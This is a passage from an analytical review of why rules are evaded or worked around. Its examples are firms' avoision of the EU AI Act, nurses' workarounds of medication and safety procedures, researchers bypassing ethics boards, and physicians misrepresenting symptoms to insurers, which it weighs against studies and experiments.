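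### Avoision under the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the same reasoning to the EU AI Act. They cite estimates that complying could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. Outright evasion would be a poor way to save €400,000, because the maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is at least €15 million, and a 3% chance of paying it would outweigh the saving. But a frontier developer's burden may be much larger, especially if compliance delays a release. Yew and colleagues conclude that the cost of compliance tempts firms to escape the Act's requirements while the fines encourage them to stay within its letter, which favours avoision.

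Suppose the firm without scruples in the worked example could also spend $500,000 on a redesign after which the rule arguably did not apply. With a penalty of $1 million, it would still evade, because the expected penalty is only $300,000. If legislators raised the penalty to $10 million, evading would cost $3 million on average and complying would cost $2 million, so the firm would stop evading but would choose the redesign instead of complying.

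Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the Act into three tiers. In the first, a firm claims to be outside the law's scope. The Act covers systems that work with some autonomy and infer their outputs from their inputs, but not traditional software that follows rules written by people. Many products mix the two or leave the final decision to a person, and the definition does not settle how much AI a product needs for the Act to cover it. The Act's geographical reach is also open to argument, because it depends partly on whether a system's output is used in the EU. Its drafters anticipated some circumvention and covered output that foreign companies intend for use there. But if other software or a person processes the output first, it may be unclear whether what reaches the EU is still the output of an AI system. Yew and colleagues compare this with the response to the EU's rules on genetically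 modified crops, when some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

At the second tier, a firm claims an exemption. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, but does not clearly exclude commercial research or require anyone to publish the findings. Japan used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The Act also relaxes the rules for open-source AI without saying exactly which licences qualify. This exemption is less useful to frontier developers, because it does not cover general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Legislators wanted the exemptions to encourage innovation, but a firm may be able to meet the conditions without giving the public much in return.

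At the third tier, a firm accepts that the Act applies but claims a category with lighter duties. The duties depend on the type of AI, its level of risk and the firm's role, such as the "provider" that puts a system on the market or the "deployer" that uses it. A system intended for education can count as high-risk, whereas a general-purpose model that schools happen to use carries fewer duties. Companies often assess their own category, which depends partly on how they describe their product and role. Microsoft has used a similar argument under EU data protection law, saying that a school was responsible for informing students about their data because it was the data's controller. Firms can also stay below numerical thresholds, such as those for the computing power used in training.

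The taxonomy is a set of hypotheses, since Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act and courts had yet to interpret it. They also included only strategies that would make economic sense for a firm, so the taxonomy rests on the deterrence view and cannot confirm it. Paz (2025) makes the same assumption in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, which describes such gaming as a rational adaptation to competition and limited resources. If that is right, even a regulator that companies respect will face gaming. Yew and colleagues accordingly propose changes to the law's text and its enforcement: clearer definitions, exemptions with conditions that match their purpose, and independent risk assessments.

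### Protective technology that weakens oversight

A firm can also lower the expected cost of a law through technology that has a good reputation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, take this idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how developers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish technology that helps a firm avoid existing rules from technology that helps it influence future ones.

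Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data so that Google could tell whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said that neither side could see the other's identifying information. Companies can argue that such data is no longer personal and that privacy law does not cover it, even though they learn more about what people buy. Technology can also make inspection harder, which would lower p in the model. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, would make it hard to give regulators direct access to the data.

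Yew and Judge include safety evaluations among their examples of influence over future law. AI companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but too immature to support detailed legislation. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about a proposed California law that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such claims steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

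The two claims about evaluations are compatible, because a test can be good enough to inform a company's own decisions and still change too quickly to write into a statute. Later legislation fits the argument only in part. California's SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory for large developers and lists the topics they must cover, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and cybersecurity, but it lets developers decide what to commit to on each one.

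Encryption that keeps a company from reading its users' messages also keeps thieves from reading them, and Yew and Judge do not argue that such technologies fail to protect anyone. The company would have a reason to offer encryption even if no regulator asked for the messages. The fact that a safety measure reduces oversight is therefore weak evidence of why a company adopted it.

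## The view that workarounds repair rules that do not fit the work

On the misfit view, many people who work around a rule share its purpose, but following it in the case at hand would defeat that purpose or sacrifice something more important. People who resent a rule or profit from breaking it, by contrast, may not care whether they defeat its purpose.

A typical case comes from *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), a study of nurses in two Australian hospitals. Policy required nurses to wheel a computer to the bedside when they gave medicines, to check the drug and the patient against the electronic record. But a computer taken into an infectious patient's room can carry resistant bacteria to the next patient, and nurses often left it at the door. One said she had to weigh the risk of spreading infection against the risk of a medication error. She might have done the same even if she admired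 her managers and had nothing to gain.

Nurses who left the computer outside still had to check the medicine. Some wrote the details on paper or memorised them, and others had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the record aloud. The researchers call these secondary workarounds. Having a colleague read aloud preserves most of the original check, far more than relying on a busy nurse's memory.

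### Work as planned and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as planned, which they usually call "work-as-imagined", from work as done. A procedure describes the work as planned. Its writers cannot foresee every situation, and they often do not consult the people who will have to follow it.

A procedure can differ greatly from the work it governs. Tucker and Spear (2006), in *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, report minute-by-minute records of 11 nurses' shifts at six American hospitals. The average task lasted 3.1 minutes, and the nurses switched between patients about every 11 minutes. In an eight-hour shift they met an average of 8.4 operational failures, in which the hospital did not provide the medicine, information, equipment or help they needed. The sample is tiny, but Tucker and Spear chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing,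 and most of the nurses were experienced enough to train others. A procedure that assumes a nurse can go through one patient's medicines without interruption would not fit the work of any of these nurses.

Barcode procedures can fail to match the work in many ways. In 2008 Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround in barcode scanning and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck patients' barcodes to the computer cart or carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart. Other studies reviewed by Debono and colleagues describe wristbands that would not scan reliably and carts that took longer to wheel into the room than it took to type the patient's seven-digit number. With so many causes, a hospital that replaces its scanners will still have most of the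 workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still lists poor fit with clinical work among the factors that undermine the technology's benefits.

Debono and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found that a mismatch between new technology or policies and existing workflows was one of the most common causes of workarounds. Getting care to patients on time was one of the most common motives. Nurses also worked around a rule when they thought following it was more dangerous than breaking it. In one emergency department, some went without protective gloves when the only ones available were the wrong size, because they thought badly fitting gloves made a needle injury more likely.

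*Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 papers and looked only at rules meant to promote safety. Organisational causes, such as heavy workloads, poor training and contradictory rules, appeared in 25 of the papers. At one hospital, a do-not-resuscitate order was valid for up to a year, but policy required clinicians to enter it again at every readmission. For some patients who came back every week, clinicians entered it only once. In a Japanese study, 73% of doctors had moved concentrated potassium, a restricted drug that can stop the heart, from its prefilled syringe into an empty one to give it to patients they thought needed it.

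These cases show that competent people sometimes judge a safety rule to be wrong for the patient in front of them, but not that the judgement was correct. A clinician who skips the repeat order saves time, but staff at the next admission may not find the order. Clark and colleagues also included only papers that treat adaptation by staff as a possible source of safety, so their finding that papers reported benefits for patients more often than harms is weak evidence about workarounds in general.

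### What nurses say about it

The Australian study combined observation with interviews, which matters because nurses do not always admit to workarounds. The researchers first mapped every step each hospital prescribed for giving medicines. They then compared those steps with what nurses did over 91 shifts on six wards, and held 46 interviews and seven focus groups. Nearly all of the 113 participants were nurses. Because the study grew out of doctoral research, with a related thesis dated 2014, it describes older computer systems than its publication date suggests.

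Nurses described workarounds both as a sign of an expert who can think for herself and as unsafe departures from the rules, and sometimes the same nurse held both views. One told an interviewer that she never used workarounds, but the researchers had seen her use them, and in a focus group she agreed that they were a normal part of the job. Another said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, as policy required, patients would die waiting for their other drugs.

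Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, heard similar accounts from 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital. One called the procedures "not quite applicable" to daily work. Another sometimes skipped a step because "thirty seconds seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". Here the misfit view is hard to tell apart from the burden view, perhaps even for the nurse, because the difference depends on how she uses the time. A nurse who spends the thirty seconds on a patient in pain is correcting a rule that ignores how little time she has, whereas the rule is simply a burden to her if she skips the step to finish her shift on time.

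In *Human Factors Evaluation of the Use of Workarounds Among Obstetric Nurses*, 97% of participants said they preferred to follow procedures when possible. This fits the view that workarounds repair ill-fitting rules, but is weak evidence for it, because each nurse decides what counts as possible.

Some of the Australian nurses' behaviour had more to do with reputation than with patients. One hospital's computer system displayed a warning about late medicines next to the patient's name, where colleagues could easily work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there thought the warning would make others see them as lazy or unable to cope. At the other hospital, where staff saw the warning only when they opened a patient's chart, most nurses found it a useful reminder. Some nurses gave medicines early and waited until the scheduled time to record them, which kept the work moving and made them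 look compliant. The deterrence view explains the false record well, because a nurse gains by appearing punctual and the computer cannot detect when the patient swallowed the tablet, but it is the misfit view that explains why the timetable was hard to keep.

### How a quick fix hides the fault

Workarounds seldom lead to better rules, and Tucker and Edmondson (2003) explain why in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*. They distinguish first-order problem solving, in which a worker gets past an obstacle and carries on, from second-order problem solving, in which the worker also does something about the cause. They counted even telling a manager or the department responsible as second-order.

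Researchers observed 26 nurses for a total of 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing supplies or information and the rest were errors. In 93% of the problems, the nurse found a way to continue and did nothing more, and in only 7% did the nurse's response draw anyone's attention to the cause. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have prevented.

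One night nurse ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took several sets, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes. But whoever supplied her unit did not learn that it had run out, and the other unit now had less linen for its own patients. The next night's nurse could face the same shortage and solve it the same way. When nurses cope better with such problems, other people have less reason to think that something is wrong.

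The nurses cared about the cause, but they had little time and took pride in coping without help. When they needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to instead of those best placed to correct the problem. ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* adds that staff who report small failures risk being seen as complainers. When one nurse telephoned another unit about a specialised bed that a new colleague had wrongly left behind, she began by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble.

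Most of these problems concerned supplies and information, so the 93% figure does not measure how often staff keep quiet about a bad rule. That proportion could well be higher, because a nurse who reports that a rule is unworkable, unlike one who reports missing linen, may have to admit that she has been breaking it. Box-ticking also hides bad rules. If nurses sign for medication at the scheduled time regardless of when they gave it, a manager who looks at the records will conclude that the timetable works.

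### How an exception becomes routine

A workaround adopted for an unusual situation can become the normal way of working. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights and came to treat it as acceptable because those flights had ended safely.

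The same thing can happen on a ward. HPSO, an insurer for health professionals, explains that someone who uses a workaround without bad consequences tends to use it again, and practice drifts away from the standard. But a lack of bad consequences is weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare. Suppose skipping an identity check harms one patient in 1,000. A nurse who skips it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and will reasonably feel that her experience supports the workaround. A hospital whose nurses skip the check 100,000 times should expect about 100 injuries.

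Colleagues then spread the habit. Debono and colleagues found that senior staff pass workarounds on to junior staff informally. In the Australian study, nurses who moved between wards adopted each ward's practices to avoid disrupting the team. A newcomer may learn the shortcut without learning what made it safe. In long-term care, for example, nurses more often scanned a substitute wristband that no patient was wearing, probably because they knew their patients by sight. Recognising a patient is a reasonable check for a nurse who has cared for him for months, but a temporary nurse who copies the habit on her first night does not yet know the patients.

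A workaround may have begun as a sensible repair and continued after the hospital fixed the original problem, so its existence does not prove that the rule is still wrong. Clark and colleagues describe a related fear that many small adaptations, each tolerable on its own, will together move an organisation closer to the limit of safe performance.

### Workarounds and harm to patients

For a long time there was little evidence on whether workarounds hurt patients. Debono and colleagues found no study that had measured a benefit to patient safety, though several suggested there was a benefit. One study found that nurses who failed to check a patient's identity were more likely to make an error with an intravenous medicine.

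In *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020) examined pressure injuries, or bedsores, which develop when a patient lies in one position for too long. Nurses can usually prevent them by inspecting the skin and turning immobile patients about every two hours, but this takes time, and turning requires at least two people. A unit's rate of pressure injuries is therefore a fair sign of whether patients are getting basic care.

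The researchers surveyed 4,741 nurses at 63 American hospitals. To make honest answers easier, they asked nurses how often workarounds and operational failures happened on their unit, rather than what they did themselves. Nine questions covered workarounds, such as taking supplies from other units, taking shortcuts with barcode scanning and marking routine laboratory tests as urgent. Ten more covered operational failures, such as missing supplies and colleagues unavailable to help. The researchers then matched the answers with 21,965 patient examinations on 262 units at 56 of the hospitals. In 390 of these examinations, trained nurses had found at least one hospital-acquired pressure injury.

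Overall, units with more workarounds did not have significantly more pressure injuries. The researchers found a pattern only when they took operational failures into account. The table shows the average number of pressure injuries per 1,000 patients, with units divided at the median score for workarounds and for operational failures.

| | Fewer workarounds | More workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operational failures | 16 | 23 |
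| More operational failures | 26 | 25 |

In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between patients, units and hospitals, an increase of one standard deviation in workarounds went with about a 50% higher risk of injury to patients on units where supplies and support very rarely failed. The model implies about a 17% higher risk on units with an average level of failures. Where failures were very frequent, more workarounds went with slightly fewer injuries, but the difference could be due to chance.

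These results rule out the version of the misfit view in which workarounds are harmless because nurses use them for their patients' sake. On the well-supplied units, many workarounds were probably shortcuts that met no patient need. The researchers checked this by looking separately at three workarounds that break policy to save time, including using one patient's medicine for another, and found the same pattern. Taking supplies from another unit, a direct response to a shortage, was not significantly related to injuries at any level of failure.

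The study is less decisive about rules that do not fit. Its measure of operational failures mostly counts missing items and people, so a well-stocked, well-staffed unit could still have unworkable procedures. The study also shows only an association. Skipping a barcode scan does not itself cause bedsores, but frequent workarounds may be a sign that a unit's staff are careless about many things, including turning patients. The bottom row of the table still gives managers a reason for caution. When staff rarely used workarounds despite frequent failures, their patients did no better than other patients, and Tucker and colleagues warn that reducing workarounds without reducing the failures might harm patients.

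### What a regulator can learn from a workaround

If a rule does not fit the work, heavier penalties may produce better concealment rather than better compliance. In the deterrence model, a firm complies once the expected penalty exceeds what it saves by breaking the rule. But a nurse who has time for only half of the required double-checks cannot comply, however heavy the penalty. She can either leave patients without medicine or sign for checks that nobody made.

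Workarounds are useful to rule writers because they show where a rule conflicts with the work. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory observes that some organisations adapt clinical practice to the system while others do the opposite, and suggests that adapting the system may work better. Of the 27 papers that Clark and colleagues reviewed, 12 describe workarounds as an important source of learning, provided that the organisation knows about them.

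Fear of punishment can keep staff from reporting that a rule is impractical. In the Australian study, hospital policy reserved the keys to the drug cupboard for permanent staff, but managers sometimes put a temporary nurse in charge of a ward and ignored the breach. One such nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong. The managers needed the ward staffed and the nurse risked being blamed, so neither had much reason to report the problem with the policy. Debono and colleagues report that nurses are more likely to tackle the cause of a problem when they feel psychologically safe, meaning they can speak up without expecting humiliation or reprisal.

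A regulator can protect people who report without tolerating every workaround. *I know I shouldn't but …* proposes sorting policies like traffic lights. Staff could work around a green policy when doing so helped the patient, would need a senior colleague's guidance for an orange one, and could never work around a red one. The study also recommends abolishing rules that add little safety, such as the bedside double-check, which research suggests has minimal benefit unless the second nurse checks independently. The traffic-light scheme is adapted from one for prescribing antibiotics. Its use for workarounds is still only a proposal, and someone would have to decide which policies are red.

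An amnesty for people who report workarounds would also attract those who cut corners for convenience and blame the rule. A regulator could partly guard against this by comparing hospitals. If many well-staffed and well-supplied hospitals report the same workaround, the rule is probably the cause. If only a few do, the regulator should first look at how those hospitals are run.

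## Whether burden causes evasion: research consent rules and experiments on clinicians

Researchers' accounts of deceiving their ethics boards don't show how common this is or whether a lighter process would have prevented it. Surveys give a rough estimate of how common it is. The strongest evidence on whether burden causes evasion comes from experiments in which investigators made the permitted action slower or harder for nurses and physicians and recorded how many chose a forbidden one.

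### How often researchers bypass the rules

In 2002 the sociologist Brian Martinson and two colleagues surveyed American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, asking whether they had done any of a list of questionable things in the previous three years. More than 3,200 early- and mid-career scientists replied. *Naughty Scientists* (Dagani, 2005) reports that 0.3% of them, or about 10, admitted ignoring major rules that protect people in research. SAFS, a Canadian academic-freedom society, reports that 7%, or about 220, admitted ignoring "minor" ones.

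Both figures are probably too low for researchers who study people. Dagani points out that the worst offenders may have been reluctant to take part, even with a promise of anonymity. The percentages also cover everyone who replied, including any scientists who work only with mice and so have no consent rules to ignore. But some of the questions were vague enough that innocent conduct could count as a breach, and a "minor" breach could be as small as filing a form late.

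Among the scientists, 0.3% admitted ignoring major protections for people, and the same share admitted falsifying data. Far more admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder (15.5%) or keeping inadequate records (27.5%).

A survey at one Ethiopian university found a much higher figure. In *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, 17.2% of 244 respondents reported not obtaining proper informed consent. The researchers classed this as circumventing the regulations, but about a third of the respondents had no training in research ethics. Someone who never learned what proper consent requires can fail to obtain it without intending to evade the rules.

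Surveys like these also miss people who arrange their work so that the rules don't apply. For example, a researcher who labels a study as something else can truthfully say they ignored no rule.

### Ways around an ethics board

In Britain, research in the National Health Service (NHS) needs approval from the Health Research Authority, but evaluating an existing service does not need ethical approval. The boundary between the two is unclear. *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance* (Snooks, Khanom and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which one respondent complained that universities and the NHS define them differently, creating a risk of "game-playing".

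A doctor with a new treatment can avoid review by calling it ordinary care. In *Research ethics committees*, Hemminki (2005) repeats the paediatrician Richard Smithells's remark that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients but not to all of them. Giving it to half counts as research because it would let him compare the two groups. Hemminki argues that this difference may tempt physicians to introduce innovations without a proper trial. More patients would then receive the untested treatment, and doctors would learn less about whether it works. Hemminki draws on experience of Finnish ethics committees and does not estimate how many physicians do so.

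Researchers can also look for a more lenient ethics board. For *Experiences of research ethics committee members and scientists*, Ssali, Poland and Seeley (2020) interviewed five members of the ethics committee at the Uganda Virus Research Institute and five scientists who worked on HIV trials. Committee members said that when they asked for changes to a study, the institute's outside partners sometimes took it to a different board and then went ahead, but that this was not common. A second application means more paperwork, so these partners were probably trying to escape an unwelcome decision rather than a burdensome process. Respondents to the British survey also complained that committees were inconsistent, which gives researchers a reason to choose among them.

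The most cautious response is to abandon the study. Snooks and colleagues counted 73 comments about approvals deterring, restricting or changing research. One person had avoided setting up studies and reported a general feeling that the Health Research Authority "should be avoided if possible". Others went ahead with worse studies. One respondent said that researchers didn't bother to change a sentence in a participant leaflet, even when the change would have improved the study, because it required a formal amendment.

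A count of violations would leave all of this out, because someone who drops a study breaks no rule. Future patients lose whatever the study would have discovered. Hemminki feared that trials started by researchers themselves might disappear, leaving only those with a rich sponsor. If so, the burden would change who does research as well as how much is done.

Some researchers instead ask the board to waive consent, because they consider consent impractical to obtain. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, reviewed 42 articles and found four interpretations of "impractical": asking for consent is too demanding for the researchers, makes the results invalid, harms the participant, or is meaningless to the participant. In one study of two painkillers, family doctors struggled to recruit enough patients because of the consent procedure,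 even though the researchers had tried to make it easy. Laurijssen and colleagues don't think hardship for researchers is a sufficient reason to waive consent, because researchers have a duty to design studies in which people can consent.

Others try to change the rules. Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 36 articles on trials that compare treatments, often ones doctors already use, under ordinary clinical conditions. They report that all the authors who discussed oversight considered it burdensome, and that most of the literature favoured simpler consent, or none, when the risks were low. Under one proposal, a doctor would explain the trial during a normal appointment and note the patient's agreement in the medical record instead of using a signed form. Goldstein and colleagues reply that oversight also protects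 people's freedom to refuse and the public's trust in research, so low risk alone does not justify simplifying or waiving consent.

### What British researchers complain about

Snooks and colleagues received 252 replies to their online survey in May and June 2021, mostly from university researchers and NHS staff. They divided the answers about problems into 684 comments, covering ethical approval, permission from individual NHS sites and access to data. The table shows six of the categories.

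| Complaint | Comments |
|---|---|
| Delays | 141 |
| Systems that do not work together | 139 |
| Bureaucracy and repetition | 103 |
| Requirements out of proportion to the risk, or inflexible | 95 |
| Inconsistent decisions | 35 |
| Defensive, risk-averse or aggressive staff and committees | 21 |

Most of these complaints are about the time and effort that approval takes. Far fewer are about rudeness or hostility, although inconsistent decisions are also a failure of procedural justice. The 95 comments about disproportionate requirements are more consistent with the misfit view than with the burden view. One respondent objected to the number of forms needed for a simple interview study and blamed a system built for randomised trials.

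Only a few of the comments describe anyone avoiding approval, and people who complain about a repetitive form have often filled it in. The counts also don't measure how common each grievance is among researchers, because one person could contribute several comments and there is no response rate. The invitation went out through a mailing list and Twitter with a request to pass it on, and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply. Even so, 118 comments praised the nationally coordinated systems and 59 praised helpful staff.

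### Unfair treatment and admitted misbehaviour

In their report on the 2002 survey, Martinson and his colleagues listed "difficult, sometimes unreasonable regulatory, social, and managerial demands" among the pressures that could compromise scientists' integrity. But the survey percentages alone could not show whether regulation had that effect.

Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists’ Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, examined the related idea that unfair treatment leads scientists to misbehave. Scientists who perceived more unfairness in how decisions were made, or in who received what, reported more misbehaviour. A follow-up, *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity*, used a survey sent to 5,000 randomly selected faculty members at 50 leading American research universities. Those who considered their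 workplace fair reported less misbehaviour and more of the conduct that the researchers classed as ideal.

These results fit Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's argument, but other explanations are possible. As with the ethics-board stories, the complaint of unfairness may be an excuse. Losing the competition for grants may also lead a scientist both to resent the system and to cut corners to catch up, without the resentment causing the misconduct. And, as in Tyler's Chicago survey, people who want to make a good impression may understate both their sense of unfairness and their misconduct.

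The surveys are also only loosely related to ethics boards. The follow-up asked about fairness in the workplace, and most of the misbehaviour in the 2002 survey had nothing to do with consent. A professor who feels cheated out of laboratory space may become careless about keeping records, but that doesn't show that a professor whose ethics board is slow will stop asking participants for consent.

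Another survey, *Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences*, asked 429 biology faculty members to read scenarios about questionable conduct and estimate the chance that they would do the same. They also rated how wrong the action was, how likely detection and punishment were, and how fairly their university allocated resources. Because the same people gave all these ratings, researchers can compare how well fairness and the risk of punishment predict what people say they would do. The highest average estimate was 15%, for overlooking a collaborator's overbilling. But people may not act as they predict, and the survey did not vary how fairly their university treated them. An experiment can avoid both problems.

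### Nurses and a distant pharmacy

Anita Tucker, who helped carry out several of the observational studies of hospital nurses, later ran such an experiment. In *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (2016), she randomly placed nurses near to or far from supplies they would need. An earlier version, *Fostering Organizational Learning* (2012), describes the set-up in detail.

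Tucker rented exhibition booths at American nursing conferences and paid each nurse $10 to prepare the 11 a.m. medicines for three fictitious patients. The medicines were realistic fakes, and the nurse simulated giving them by putting them into a clear pouch labelled with the patient's name. The nurses did not know that their stations lacked a heart pill for one patient and an insulin syringe for another.

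A nurse could fetch both items from a table that served as the pharmacy. Tucker calls this a policy-compliant workaround, because the nurse gets past the shortage without breaking a rule. But each station also offered a way to finish the task that hospitals commonly forbid. The nurse could take the pill from another patient's drawer, or measure the insulin with a syringe marked in millilitres instead of units. The insulin contained 100 units per millilitre, so the nurse had to convert a dose of 8 units to 0.08 ml. If the nurse misplaced the decimal point and drew up 0.8 ml, the patient would get ten times the dose. In a pilot with 25 nurses and no pharmacy table, five made a tenfold error.

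The distance experiment involved 70 nurses. The pharmacy was in the same booth for 24 of them and next door, a round trip of about 30 feet, for another 24. The other 22 had to walk about 160 feet there and back. Of all the nurses, 37% used at least one of the forbidden solutions. Tucker reports a correlation of 0.52 between working at the farthest station and breaking policy, but does not give rates for each distance. These figures imply that about 20% of the nurses at the closer stations broke policy, compared with more than 70% at the farthest one.

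This is good evidence that burden can cause people to go around a rule. Because Tucker assigned the stations at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to more careless nurses being placed far from the pharmacy. Nobody had treated the distant nurses unfairly, and the only thing they had to resent was a walk that takes most people less than a minute. The correct supplies were available and suited the task, so the misfit view doesn't explain the result well either.

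The deterrence view might explain the result at the farthest station, because nurses there not only had a longer walk but were also out of the experimenters' sight and so less likely to be seen. Nurses who shared the booth next to the pharmacy with the experimenters broke policy about as often as nurses in the pharmacy booth. This suggests that the walk mattered more than the supervision, but the experiment did not vary the two separately. Even the effect of the walk is compatible with the deterrence view, since a nurse with a longer walk saves more by breaking the rule.

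Nurses also broke policy for reasons other than burden. In two companion experiments, the pharmacy table was between the stations, only a few steps away, yet 22% of nurses in one and 32% in the other used a forbidden solution. Both experiments tried to change the nurses' motives. In one, some of the 79 nurses could win $5 for a charity if the next group worked quickly and without errors, but the prize had no detectable effect on how often they broke policy. In the other, 53 nurses watched a short video about either improving hospital procedures as part of the job or drawing up insulin. Those who saw the video about improvement may have broken policy slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

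The evidence that distance endangered the imaginary patients is weaker. Nurses who broke policy were more likely to draw up the wrong dose of insulin, including tenfold overdoses. But nurses at the farthest station made no more insulin errors overall than those next to the pharmacy. Some had only borrowed a pill, which involves no conversion. The setting was also artificial, so nurses may not have thought a pretend patient was worth a walk, or may have taken more care than usual because a researcher was recording the result. They also had to rely on the policies they knew from their own hospitals, and one suggestion collected during the experiments was that the station had no policy on which syringe to use for insulin.

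One useful effect of the longer walk was that more nurses offered suggestions when asked. When a message on the computer invited suggestions after the task, 68% of the nurses at the farthest station wrote one, compared with 12.5% of those in the pharmacy booth. Field studies have found that nurses seldom report the causes of such problems, and few did so here during the task. At the farthest station, only 18% spoke up then to get the system fixed. A heavy burden may therefore give people something to report, but the organisation still has to ask them and give them time to answer.

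The 2016 article adds a second experiment, which varied both the nurses' distance from the supplies and their access to the "process owner", the person responsible for the process that had failed. Among nurses far from the supplies, those with good access to this person were more likely to use a policy-compliant solution. The process owner may have made compliance easier by helping, or the nurses may have behaved better with someone in authority nearby. Either way, good access did not shorten the walk, which suggests that an organisation can reduce the breaches a burden causes without removing the burden. Tucker recommends making problems hard to work around, so that staff report them, and giving staff ready access to the person who can fix them. Without that access, Tucker expects nurses to break policy.

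### Physicians and the insurer's appeals process

Physicians face a similar choice when an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment. They can accept the refusal, appeal it, or misrepresent the patient's symptoms so the treatment qualifies. The physician Rachel Werner and colleagues asked doctors what they would do and varied the circumstances, including how hard it was to appeal. Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment* reports that 11% of physicians supported misrepresentation. Physicians were more likely to support it when an appeal would take hours instead of minutes, when the appeal was unlikely to succeed, and when the disease was serious.

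The effect of a longer appeal supports the burden view, because the insurer's decision is the same and only the time needed to challenge it honestly has changed. The other two results need a different explanation. A poor chance of success makes an honest appeal less useful even if it takes no time. Physicians were also more willing to lie about heart disease than about a sore back, which burden alone would not explain. They appear to weigh the lie against the harm to the patient, which fits the misfit view. Werner said that even physicians who accept the need to restrict costs don't necessarily apply this to their own patients.

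The physicians were saying what they would do in hypothetical cases, where neither honesty nor deception had consequences. An earlier survey, sent to 1,124 physicians in 1998, asked about real conduct, and 720 replied. According to Relias Media's *Reports From The Field*, nearly 40% had manipulated an insurer's rules in the past year. The most common method was exaggerating how ill a patient was, which 28% had done, while 24% had changed a diagnosis on a bill and 10% had recorded symptoms that the patient did not have. Some physicians had used more than one method.

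The 40% figure is compatible with Werner's much lower 11%, because the survey counted anyone who had used any of these tactics even once in a year, including mild exaggeration, while Werner asked about particular cases. According to MPA Media's *Health Fraud or "Covert Advocacy?"*, physicians were more likely to have manipulated the rules if they thought it necessary for good care, if patients often asked them to, or if they found appointments too short. The researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate concern for patients from financial motives, because a lie that gets a treatment covered can benefit both the patient and the doctor.

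### When an approval rule disappears

Researchers can also study cause by looking at what happens when an organisation removes a burdensome rule. Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz did this in *Revealed Opportunism* (2016), a study of Leumit Health Services, an Israeli health plan. Its doctors needed approval before prescribing an expensive type of blood-pressure drug. They could get it by showing that the patient had suffered side effects, such as a cough, from a cheaper type. The plan dropped the requirement in stages, ending in 2011, as cheap generic versions reached the market.

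The researchers examined the records of 151,845 patients who took the cheaper drugs over ten years. Doctors recorded side effects in 10 of every 1,000 new patients in 2007 and 4.6 in 2012. Among patients who had taken the drugs for at least a year, the rate fell from 5.4 per 1,000 in 2008 to 1.9 in 2012. The fall in this group is more suspicious, because a cough caused by the drug usually starts early in treatment. Kahan and colleagues conclude that some doctors had probably invented side effects to get approval.

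But doctors may instead have stopped recording real side effects once they had no need to. In other studies, between 1% and 39% of patients on the cheaper drugs developed a cough or tight airways. The rate in the Israeli records peaked at only 1%, so doctors were probably leaving out many real cases throughout. The decline among new patients also began before the plan lifted any of the requirements, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who still needed approval.

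Even if some of the entries were false, the study could not separate the effect of the burden from the effect of the gain, because abolishing the requirement both saved doctors the trouble of applying and removed any benefit from recording a cough the patient didn't have. Some of the doctors seem to have believed, wrongly, that the expensive drugs worked better, and may have thought they were protecting their patients from a bad rule.

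### A study that could separate the explanations

None of this research measures whether a lighter or fairer ethics review would lead fewer researchers to bypass it. A decisive study would randomly assign researchers to different kinds of review while keeping the protections for participants the same. Some would get a decision in two weeks and others would wait the usual time. Half of each group would get reasons for the decision and a chance to reply, and the other half would get a standard letter. The investigators would also tell half the researchers in every group to expect an audit.

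If waiting drives people to bypass review, the faster process should reduce bypassing even when the board gives no reasons. If unfairness drives them to it, reasons and a chance to reply should help even when the decision is slow. If the deterrence view is right, the warning about audits should have the largest effect. If the misfit view is right, none of these changes will make much difference to someone whose interview study has to follow rules written for drug trials, so testing that view also means changing some requirements to fit the research.

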